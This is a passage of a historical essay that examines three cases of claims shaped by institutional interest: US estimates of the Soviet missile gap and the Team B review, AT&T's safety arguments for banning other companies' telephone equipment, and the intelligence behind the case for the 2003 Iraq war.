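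|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 possible as early as mid-1960 | None | 4 in mid-1960 |
| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961, or 1962 at the latest | None | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 | Air Force: 640 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |
| August 1960 (CIA director's view) | 150 in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 | Air Force: 200, then 700. Army and Navy: 50, then 200 | 4, then 91 |
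| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961, 150–300 in mid-1963 | Air Force: at least 120, then 550. State Department: 75–125, then 200–450. Army and Navy: "a few", then 100–200 | 4, then 91 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that date, 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force: about 50, then 250 | 4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |

From 1960 the disagreements followed the agencies' budget interests. The Air Force, which would operate any new American ICBMs, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

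The Air Force justified its forecasts with a theory about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief wrote in a February 1960 dissent, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterring an attack and wanted "decisive military superiority". He then worked out how many missiles that would take and assumed that the Soviets would build them. He may well have believed this, and no document shows that Air Force analysts privately held a lower figure. The forecasts are threat inflation in the wider sense, because they went beyond the evidence, but the claim that they were deliberately false is only inferred from who stood to gain.

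The CIA also overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, although it had no missiles of its own to buy. In a 1970 retrospective in the CIA's files, Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, blamed poor evidence and the shock of Sputnik. The agency would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts did not take the lack of evidence of missile bases to mean that there were none.

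The Army's intelligence chief objected to this in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He wrote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The CIA's own analysts had calculated that a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. But according to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously. A small Soviet force suited the Army's budget, and the Navy's analysts had a poor record because they had doubted for years that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. In this case, discounting forecasts that suited the forecaster's interests led people to ignore the most accurate one.

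### The gap in Congress and the 1960 election

Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. He could not explain why in public without revealing the U-2, the secret plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. His critics heard mainly the Air Force's figures. Strategists at RAND, a research institute that the Air Force funded, also heard mainly those figures, because from 1959 the CIA no longer sent its estimates to contractors. They tested their conclusions against an assumption they thought cautious, 150 to 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies were forecasting 50.

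At a Senate hearing on 29 January 1960, Lyndon Johnson, who chaired it and would seek the presidency that year, asked Dulles why the "yardstick" had changed. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had testified that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build, not just what they could build. The change made the forecasts more accurate, but to suspicious senators it looked like a way to minimize the danger by changing how it was measured.

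John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his campaign against Nixon, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says the issue influenced a very close election. His claim had a basis in official intelligence. In November 1960 the CIA director's official forecast was still 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while Symington had put the planned American force at 65 Atlas missiles plus some others. Day's *Of myths and missiles* notes that Kennedy had an intelligence briefing as a candidate, and that historians have not established whether he toned down his speeches afterwards. The United States was in fact ahead. It had an operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

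### How satellite photographs settled the dispute

In August 1960 CORONA, a secret satellite programme run by the CIA and the Air Force, obtained its first film of the Soviet Union. That one mission yielded more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the country.

The forecasts took another year to change. In June 1961 analysts had reasonably good evidence of two to four missile complexes, but estimated that there were 10 to 15. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) says the estimate used a judgment about what they were "likely to have missed". As photographs accumulated, analysts had less room to assume that they had missed complexes. Suppose ten finished complexes had been scattered at random across the likely territory, all recognisable from above. Photographs of a fifth of that territory would miss all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and photographs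 of half of it would miss them about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas and had ruled out many suspected bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told them that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the probable explanation that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely and Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a smaller one.

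The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. SAC's intelligence officers had argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries, which photographs of empty fields could not disprove. But the new data left the Air Force isolated and gave the president a reason to overrule it. The data also improved the forecasts. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

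### The American build-up after 1961

Kennedy had already sped up the new Minuteman ICBM and the submarine-launched Polaris missile in the spring of 1961, and he did not reverse course when the gap disappeared. According to the military writer Gresham, SAC wanted 10,000 Minutemen, ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, settled on 1,000, and the Navy got 41 missile submarines. McNamara said in 1967 that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

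The build-up had other causes besides the false estimate. Kennedy faced a crisis over Berlin, pressure from generals and legislators for a larger one, and a Soviet programme that really was about to grow. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a later CIA estimate, and the United States had 1,054. The order of events fits both the view that the Air Force was eventually proved right and the view that the Soviet Union was responding to the American build-up.

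### Team B and the choice of its members

During the 1960s American analysts had mostly forecast too few Soviet missiles, perhaps in reaction to their large earlier overestimates. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned from RAND about the vulnerability of SAC's bombers, accused them of systematic underestimation. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis". Outsiders would receive the same secret data as the official analysts, known as Team A, and write a separate estimate to show how far the conclusions depended on assumptions. CIA director William Colby resisted the proposal, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it.

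Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* explains that there were three outside panels. One assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another assessed the strength of Soviet air defences. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", assessed what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists among those present Daniel Graham, a general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Paul Wolfowitz, a future deputy secretary of defense. Pipes also recruited Paul Nitze, a principal drafter of the Gaither report.

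The organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the intelligence agencies did. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, complaining that all of them had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Warnke opposed them politically, but the organisers' own account of how they chose the members supports him on this point.

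### How Team B reasoned, and how its forecasts turned out

Pipes and his colleagues thought that the CIA counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, who mostly regarded nuclear war as unwinnable. Pipes's group started from Soviet military doctrine and Russian history, and concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. Once the group had decided that this was the Soviet aim, it could explain away missing evidence.

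The clearest example concerns submarines. America's missile submarines were its safest weapons because the Soviet navy could not find them. Navies normally detect submarines by sound, and the Soviets were well behind at this. Team B reasoned that they must therefore be working on other methods. It found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the United States had not noticed. The Soviet navy did fit some submarines with sensors for detecting wakes, but no evidence emerged of a system that could track the American missile fleet. In 1960 analysts could at least say that they had not yet looked at most of the Soviet Union. Team B treated a failure to find something as a sign that it might be well hidden, so no search could have counted against its theory.

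The team's forecast for the Backfire bomber is the easiest to check. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 by early 1984, but they had about 235 that year. One excuse is that the team could not have foreseen Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's 1979 promise to build no more than 30 a year. But that was roughly the existing rate, so the promise only ruled out the acceleration that the forecast required.

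### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders can point to the 1,527 Soviet launchers. Team B had an explanation for why the Soviets kept building past rough equality with the United States, while analysts who had expected them to stop there had to find one.

Defenders of Team B also cite the CIA's decision in 1976 to roughly double its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%. The new estimate suggested that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice far more for military power than Washington had thought. But the CIA raised it mainly because it had discovered that Soviet factories were less efficient and their products more expensive, so the increase did not mean that the Soviets had twice as many weapons. The CIA had also begun the revision before Team B reported. By 1983 it had concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed to about 2%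 a year from 1976, when Team B was warning of a drive for superiority.

Team B's criticism of analytic methods has held up better than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the team's report, argues that American analysts still make some of the errors the team identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an unsigned appraisal in the CIA's files, rejects the charge of consistent underestimation as "far too simplistic" but calls the central complaint "close to the mark", because the agency had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

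An outside panel can be useful even if all its members lean the same way, as long as readers treat its report as the case for one side. Bush commissioned no panel to argue that the official estimate was too alarming. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates-A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* leaves open who was right about Soviet aims but criticises the narrow range of opinion on the panel. Accounts of the panel's conclusions reached the press within weeks. Several members joined the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending and later supplied officials to the Reagan administration.

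Balancing opposing views would not have been enough to ensure an accurate estimate. In 1960 the Army and the Air Force had opposite interests and argued freely, yet both overestimated how many launchers the Soviets would have in 1961. Satellite photographs could correct that mistake because launchers are visible from above. The 1976 dispute was about Soviet intentions, which could not be photographed, so the choice of panel members mattered more. The intelligence agencies' own treatment of the question was more balanced than Team B's. An official estimate from the same period, published by the State Department, gave both the view that Soviet leaders considered decisive superiority attainable and the view that they regarded the matter as much more open.

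## AT&T's claim that other companies' equipment would harm the telephone network

For decades, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) prohibited customers from connecting anything to its lines that it had not supplied. It argued that other companies' equipment could harm the telephone network and the people who worked on it. This claim is easier to test than one about Soviet intentions, because engineers can measure voltages. But AT&T defended the ban, which also protected it from competition, for years without proving that a rival's product had damaged the network.

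Until the mid-1950s, AT&T had a lawful monopoly on long-distance service, and on local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. It also had a monopoly on telephones and office switchboards, many of which its subsidiary Western Electric made. According to *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in a later antitrust case, AT&T kept its equipment monopoly after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired simply by banning "foreign attachments". The ban was part of its tariffs, the terms of service that it filed with state regulators and later with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T could cut off a customer who broke the ban.

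### The harms that AT&T described

AT&T's lawyers listed the dangers in their brief for the Litton case:

| Fault in a customer's equipment | What it could cause |
|---|---|
| Improper voltage | Electric shocks to customers and telephone workers |
| Excessive signal power | Noise, and other people's voices on the line |
| Electrical imbalance between the line's two wires, usually from bad grounding | The same |
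| Wrong control signals (the pulses or tones that dialling sends) | Wrong numbers, false busy signals and incorrect bills |

All of these harms can happen. AT&T also had reason to worry about small faults, because it was responsible for the whole network. A customer might put up with a cheap telephone that hummed, but many such telephones could spoil other people's calls. Still, listing possible harms doesn't show how likely they are. The historian Peter Temin writes that in the 1940s and 1950s the FCC eagerly accepted tenuous arguments for the ban.

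### Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T told sellers and users that the tariffs prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948.

AT&T argued that the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that couldn't give anyone an electric shock, distorted speech. History of Computer Communications, an online history, quotes AT&T's argument that anyone who spoke to a Hush-A-Phone user would get "a lousy telephone call". AT&T called that harm because the other person was not getting what they had paid for. The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage to AT&T's facilities but could lower the speaker's voice by up to 13 decibels when pressed to the face. It upheld the ban on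 that ground in December 1955, seven years after the complaint.

In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit appeals court overturned the decision. The judges noted that AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, although this muffled the voice in much the same way. Either method affected only the two people on the call, so the court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

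The judges also criticised the procedure in a footnote. AT&T could sell a product until the FCC ordered it to stop, whereas a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. In this case the FCC had taken more than four years to decide after hearing the final arguments. Even an allegation of harm that eventually failed could therefore keep a competitor's product off the network for years.

### Carterfone

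In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its staff, its facilities or the public's service. AT&T rewrote its tariff but still banned devices that connected electrically to its equipment or linked its lines to another communications system. It applied the new tariff to the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter had begun selling in 1959. The device let someone using a two-way radio, on an oil rig for example, talk to someone on the telephone. An operator laid a telephone handset in a cradle, which passed sound between the telephone and the radio without a direct electrical connection. AT&T sold no such product, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*, but threatened to suspend service on lines that used one.

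Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question of the tariff to the FCC. By then Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, was less receptive to AT&T's arguments. Temin writes that Strassburg required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience its users. An FCC hearing examiner found that the device had no material adverse effect.

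In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment. AT&T had argued that it could not be responsible for the telephone system without absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It also feared that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that AT&T could still exclude devices that actually caused harm, and could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed. It added that telephone equipment did not need to come from a single supplier, just as the parts of a space probe did not.

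AT&T and other telephone companies asked for a delay, warning that customers' devices might have an "incalculable adverse effect" on service. The FCC's staff did not oppose the delay but considered the fear ill-founded. Other clauses in the same tariff already let a telephone company order a customer to fix equipment that was causing or likely to cause interference, and cut off anyone who refused. The FCC (1968) still granted the delay, by four votes to two. Tennessee's utility regulator, which also wanted the delay, said more frankly that the delayed decision would cost the telephone companies revenue.

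### The compulsory protective device

AT&T's new tariffs took effect in January 1969. Customers could now connect their own equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. AT&T said it preferred the box to technical standards because even good equipment could do harm if installed badly, and because it feared antitrust suits if it set and enforced standards for its competitors' products. The antitrust concern was fair, but it was a reason to let the FCC run the standards.

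An AT&T task force had considered such a box in early 1968. It was told to develop "the strongest possible case" against customers owning their equipment, but it rejected the box and recommended technical standards instead. It wrote that the box would be "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and might not give full protection.

The box cost about $6 a month, while AT&T rented out a household telephone for about $1.25. Someone who bought a telephone would therefore have paid AT&T about $72 a year for the box, while someone who rented one would have paid about $15 a year and needed no box. For office systems, Litton, an electronics company that entered the market in 1971, claimed that the requirement raised its customers' costs by 8 to 35%, depending on the type and size of system. The telephone companies said they charged only enough to recover the cost of the boxes. Litton also gave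 the example of two hotels in Atlanta with the same brand of switchboard. AT&T required a box at the hotel that had bought its switchboard from the manufacturer, but not at the one that leased from AT&T.

The FCC had let the tariffs take effect without approving them and had promised technical conferences to settle the open questions, but eight months later it had held none. In a dissent from the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions in A.T. & T. Tariff* (1969), Commissioner Nicholas Johnson mentioned complaints that the boxes were hard to obtain. He argued that a regulator's delay favors the established company by giving it time to catch up with its competitors' products.

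### The National Academy of Sciences review

The FCC lacked the engineers to judge the dispute and asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. Strassburg wanted to know whether AT&T had to supply the dialling equipment, whether the protective boxes were necessary, what standards could replace the boxes, and who should administer those standards. The Academy responded with *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970).

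Lewis Billig of MITRE, a non-profit research company, chaired the panel. Its members included an assistant vice president of AT&T, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories and an executive of a smaller telephone company. Others came from equipment makers, research institutes, government and a railroad. Several members' employers stood to gain or lose from the panel's conclusions, so the review was not strictly independent, but at least their interests conflicted with one another.

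The panel found that uncontrolled connection would be harmful, and it named the same dangers that AT&T had listed: hazardous voltages, excessive signal power, line imbalance and wrong control signals. It also judged AT&T's technical limits on signals to be sound. But it found that engineers could specify the harms and the protections clearly enough for people of ordinary technical competence to act on them, so a competitor could build a safe telephone without AT&T's special knowledge.

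The Academy's panel concluded that two remedies could protect the network, alone or together: AT&T's protective boxes, and a programme of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. AT&T later told the court in the Litton case that the panel had thought the boxes appropriate on balance, because a regulator, not a private company, should run certification. But the Academy's computer science board did not rank the remedies in its covering letter, and said the choice depended on economic and social questions outside the study.

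### AT&T's fight against certification

In 1972 an FCC advisory committee that included AT&T produced a model certification programme. AT&T's new chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification in September 1973. He told state regulators that dividing responsibility for the network might threaten its performance irreversibly.

AT&T supported its claim with figures. It reported that ordinary lines with customers' equipment produced over 25% more trouble reports than lines with only AT&T's, and that on private lines between cities the difference was at least 50%. Among customers who used their own data transmitters on private lines, 8.5% exceeded the limits on signal power. State regulators had also concluded that April, after studying 1,523 problem cases, that customers' equipment had worsened telephone service, according to History of Computer Communications.

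A trouble report shows that somebody complained, but not what caused the fault or whether it affected anyone else's service. AT&T officials later conceded that the studies did not "prove anything". The figure for signal power is better evidence, but it supports enforcing a limit on power, which certification would do.

In 1972 the director of AT&T's management sciences division told the company's managers that unauthorised equipment had been spreading for years and yet "we have not been able to produce evidence of harm to anyone". He recommended dropping the boxes. That year another executive described the box as the last hardware barrier between AT&T and unlimited competition.

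Litton left the market in early 1974 and sued. The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. After further deliberation, it found that AT&T had also filed the tariff for the boxes in bad faith. It awarded about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict, although it had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal. It also noted that several state commissions had preferred the boxes to certification, which makes it plausible that some people opposed certification in good faith.

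### Part 68: published standards in place of AT&T's control

In November 1975 the FCC found the tariffs unnecessarily restrictive and discriminatory. Some customers had long used competitors' equipment without a box, and nobody had demonstrated any harm to the network. The FCC replaced AT&T's control with rules known as Part 68, which set technical limits for equipment. A manufacturer could register a model by showing that it met the limits. Telephone companies then had to let any customer plug that model in, and their own equipment had to meet the same limits.

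The rules protect against electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, billing errors, and worse service for anyone other than the two people on the call. They don't cover worse service for those two people, which is the kind of harm AT&T had alleged against the Hush-A-Phone. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000), the agency took most of the original limits from the telephone companies' internal standards. AT&T's engineers had therefore known how to describe safe equipment, and the network could benefit from their knowledge without AT&T deciding who could sell telephones. Dangerous voltages justified a limit on voltage, which any manufacturer could meet, but they did not justify AT&T's ban or the box it later required.

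Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the rules and lost in the Fourth Circuit in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The majority wrote that the companies were trying to preserve their "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1977, more than nine years after the Carterfone decision.

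Judge Widener's dissent in that case makes a better argument for caution than the technical one. State regulators said they kept household telephone service cheap by overcharging for office equipment, and competition threatened that subsidy. Their national association estimated that competition would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980, and Widener criticised the FCC for not examining such estimates. The majority answered that states could fund the subsidy in other ways, such as charging businesses more for their lines. This was a dispute about who should pay for telephone service, which a claim about electrical safety could not settle.

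In 1983, the Second Circuit noted that nobody had ever proved, to the FCC or at the Litton trial, that competitors' equipment had harmed the network. The FCC had dropped the last requirement for special protective circuits in registered office systems five years earlier. Minor harm may have gone undetected, since AT&T was right that crosstalk and wrong numbers are hard to trace. Competition grew, and by 2000, the FCC reported, many companies were selling basic telephones at very low prices, and customers could buy modems and equipment for people with disabilities. The FCC largely credited its own rules, though cheaper electronics must have helped too.

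The technical limits remained after AT&T's monopoly ended. In a 1999 consultation, telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories told the FCC that few if any of the limits were unnecessary. The FCC then had accredited private standards organisations set them, and an industry council publishes the resulting criteria so that all manufacturers know what they may connect, according to the Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001). This would have been a mistake in 1975, when few people outside the telephone companies understood how equipment affected the network and an industry body would have depended on AT&T. By 2000, competing manufacturers had the expertise to challenge a standard that favoured one company.

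## Iraq's weapons programmes and the 2003 war

In October 2002 the US Congress authorised President George W. Bush to use force against Iraq, and in March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, argued that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no substantial stockpiles and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. One of the main claims was about the dimensions of some aluminium tubes, a question government engineers had answered correctly more than a year before the war.

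### How analysts wrote the 2002 Estimate

Vice President Dick Cheney said on 26 August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had not yet written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to the subject. Four Democratic senators asked for one in September, before Congress voted on the war. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, analysts finished it in under three weeks, largely by reusing passages from earlier papers, and skipped the usual review by outside experts. One senior official thought outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus" that agreed with the analysts.

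The public version began as an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, which a committee of senior officials from the White House and other departments had asked the CIA for in May 2002. When the senators also wanted something they could show the public, intelligence staff put declassified judgments from the Estimate at the front of that paper. The CIA published it on 4 October as *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Paul Pillar, who later wrote about politicisation, was in charge of the paper. He has since said he regrets his part in it because its purpose was to strengthen the case for war.

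Congress voted a week later. Members could read the classified Estimate, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought Iraq would use them in gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. In the Estimate, most agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes and related equipment "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment programme. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about both the tubes and the wider claim that Iraq had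 restarted its nuclear programme.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 inquiry led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, shows how strong the Energy Department's argument was. The tubes had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The department had published details of that rocket in August 2001. But the US Army's rocket specialists did not know its dimensions, and told other agencies that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

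The tubes would also have made bad centrifuges. Iraq had built a prototype before 1991 that could enrich four to five times as much uranium as a machine made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

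When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. They could now explain away any evidence against their theory that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, as Team B could with its theory about Soviet submarines. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

The Department of Energy wrongly agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and did so on weaker evidence. One of its analysts told the WMD Commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite.

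### The mobile laboratories and Curveball

The Estimate stated as fact that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. Almost all the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and shared the results with the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects information from human sources. The service sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to find out whether he was truthful, because it considered that to be the analysts' job.

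CIA analysts had several warnings before October 2002:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball, who seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English. The Germans had said that he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services noted that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile trailers took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
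- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of his account.

The CIA did not share the reports on Curveball's handling with analysts at other agencies, so most of those who approved the Estimate could not consider them. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to support Curveball. The Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator but never recalled his report, and analysts used it again in the Estimate.

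Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had tried to remove doubtful material from his speech, but nobody told him about the problems with Curveball or the notice about the other source. The WMD Commission could not establish who was to blame, because senior CIA officials denied that anyone had brought them serious doubts, and others contradicted them.

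After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers that the CIA judged to be mobile laboratories. The Iraq Survey Group determined that the trailers were almost certainly designed to make hydrogen. In January 2004, travel records confirmed that Curveball had been out of Iraq when he claimed to have been at a biological weapons site, and in May the CIA withdrew his reports.

### Uranium from Niger

The third claim was weaker, and the analysts treated it that way at first. The body of the Estimate says Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, including up to 500 tons from Niger. The analysts left the African reports out of their main conclusions and wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any of the uranium. In an annex, reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the State Department's analysts called the claims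 about Africa "highly dubious". The CIA's public paper did not mention the claims.

In September 2002, Blair's government published a version of the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, attributing it to the British. The CIA had persuaded the White House to cut a similar line from a speech in October 2002, but did not ask the White House to remove it from this address.

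By then the American government had held documents describing the supposed sale for more than three months. An Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October, and State Department analysts soon warned that they might be fake, but the CIA did not examine them properly until after the address. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, saw at once that they were forgeries, with misspelled words and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. It announced its finding on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004). The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, though it found that a Ugandan businessman had offered some in 2001 and that Iraq had apparently turned him down.

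### What the public version left out

The Senate committee compared the two American texts line by line. The last column here gives the post-war findings:

| Subject | Classified Estimate | Public paper | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons | Probably for rockets |
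| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that" all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active | Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" | No substantial stockpile |
| Small drones | Probably for biological attack, but the Air Force thinks mainly for reconnaissance | Most analysts think probably for biological attack | The assessment was wrong |

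Pillar told the committee that he had removed "we" for stylistic reasons, since nobody had decided whether the paper would carry the agencies' name. That is plausible, but a similar paper from 1998 had kept the uncertainty by using words like "probably" and "apparently". Officials also said they had not named the dissenting agencies because doing so might have shown Iraq which cover story would be believable. The need for secrecy may have justified leaving out the names, but the omission kept readers from learning that the government's nuclear experts rejected the main nuclear evidence.

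The most important omission concerned what Saddam would do with his weapons. Analysts wrote in the Estimate that Iraq seemed to be "drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the United States, and would probably attempt one if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. This was an argument against invading, although the analysts had low confidence in their ability to predict such attacks. The public paper omitted the passage, partly because of that low confidence and partly to avoid telling Saddam what the analysts thought of his plans. It also added that Iraq could use biological weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", which the committee found inconsistent with the Estimate.

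The White House released the Estimate's main judgments in July 2003, after the invasion. A year later, the CIA was still withholding almost everything else. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that had requested the full document, received 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

### The British dossier and the 45-minute claim

Blair's government published its dossier on 24 September 2002, as Parliament met to debate Iraq. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's joint assessments, took responsibility for the text, and Blair wrote a foreword. The JIC was more careful than the CIA about the aluminium tubes, and noted that it had no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear programme.

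The dossier was less careful with the claim that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In a secret assessment on 9 September, the JIC had written that the weapons could be with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. This rested on a second-hand report, which intelligence officers took to be about short-range battlefield weapons. The dossier mentioned neither point, and some newspapers reported that Iraq could hit British bases in Cyprus in that time. Papers from a 2003 judicial inquiry show that a draft had said Iraq "may be able" to use the weapons within 45 minutes. Alastair Campbell, Blair's head of communications, pointed out that the draft's summary was firmer, and the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, strengthened the wording.

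Specialists in the Ministry of Defence objected that the evidence did not justify such certainty about Iraq's chemical weapons. Colleagues overruled them, saying that a new report settled the matter but was too secret for them to see. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, withdrew that report in July 2003 and the source of the 45-minute claim in 2004.

The British government still defends its claim about uranium. An official review led by Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that the claim was well founded, because it rested on intelligence other than the forged documents. The government has not published that intelligence, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the Survey Group's finding.

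### What the five inquiries could examine

The main inquiries had different mandates, so one inquiry's silence about leaders is not a finding in their favour.

| Inquiry | What it could examine | On the intelligence | On leaders' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004 | The agencies' work and any pressure on analysts | Most major judgments overstated or unsupported | Left to a second report |
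| Butler, 2004 | British intelligence and the government's use of it, with more attention to systems than individuals | Unreliable sources and weak checks on them | The dossier lacked the JIC's warnings, but no deliberate distortion |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | The American agencies | A "major intelligence failure" | No authority to investigate |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Leaders' speeches, compared with the intelligence | Took up the 2004 findings | Most weapons claims had some support but left out doubts. Claims of an Iraqi partnership with al-Qaeda had none |
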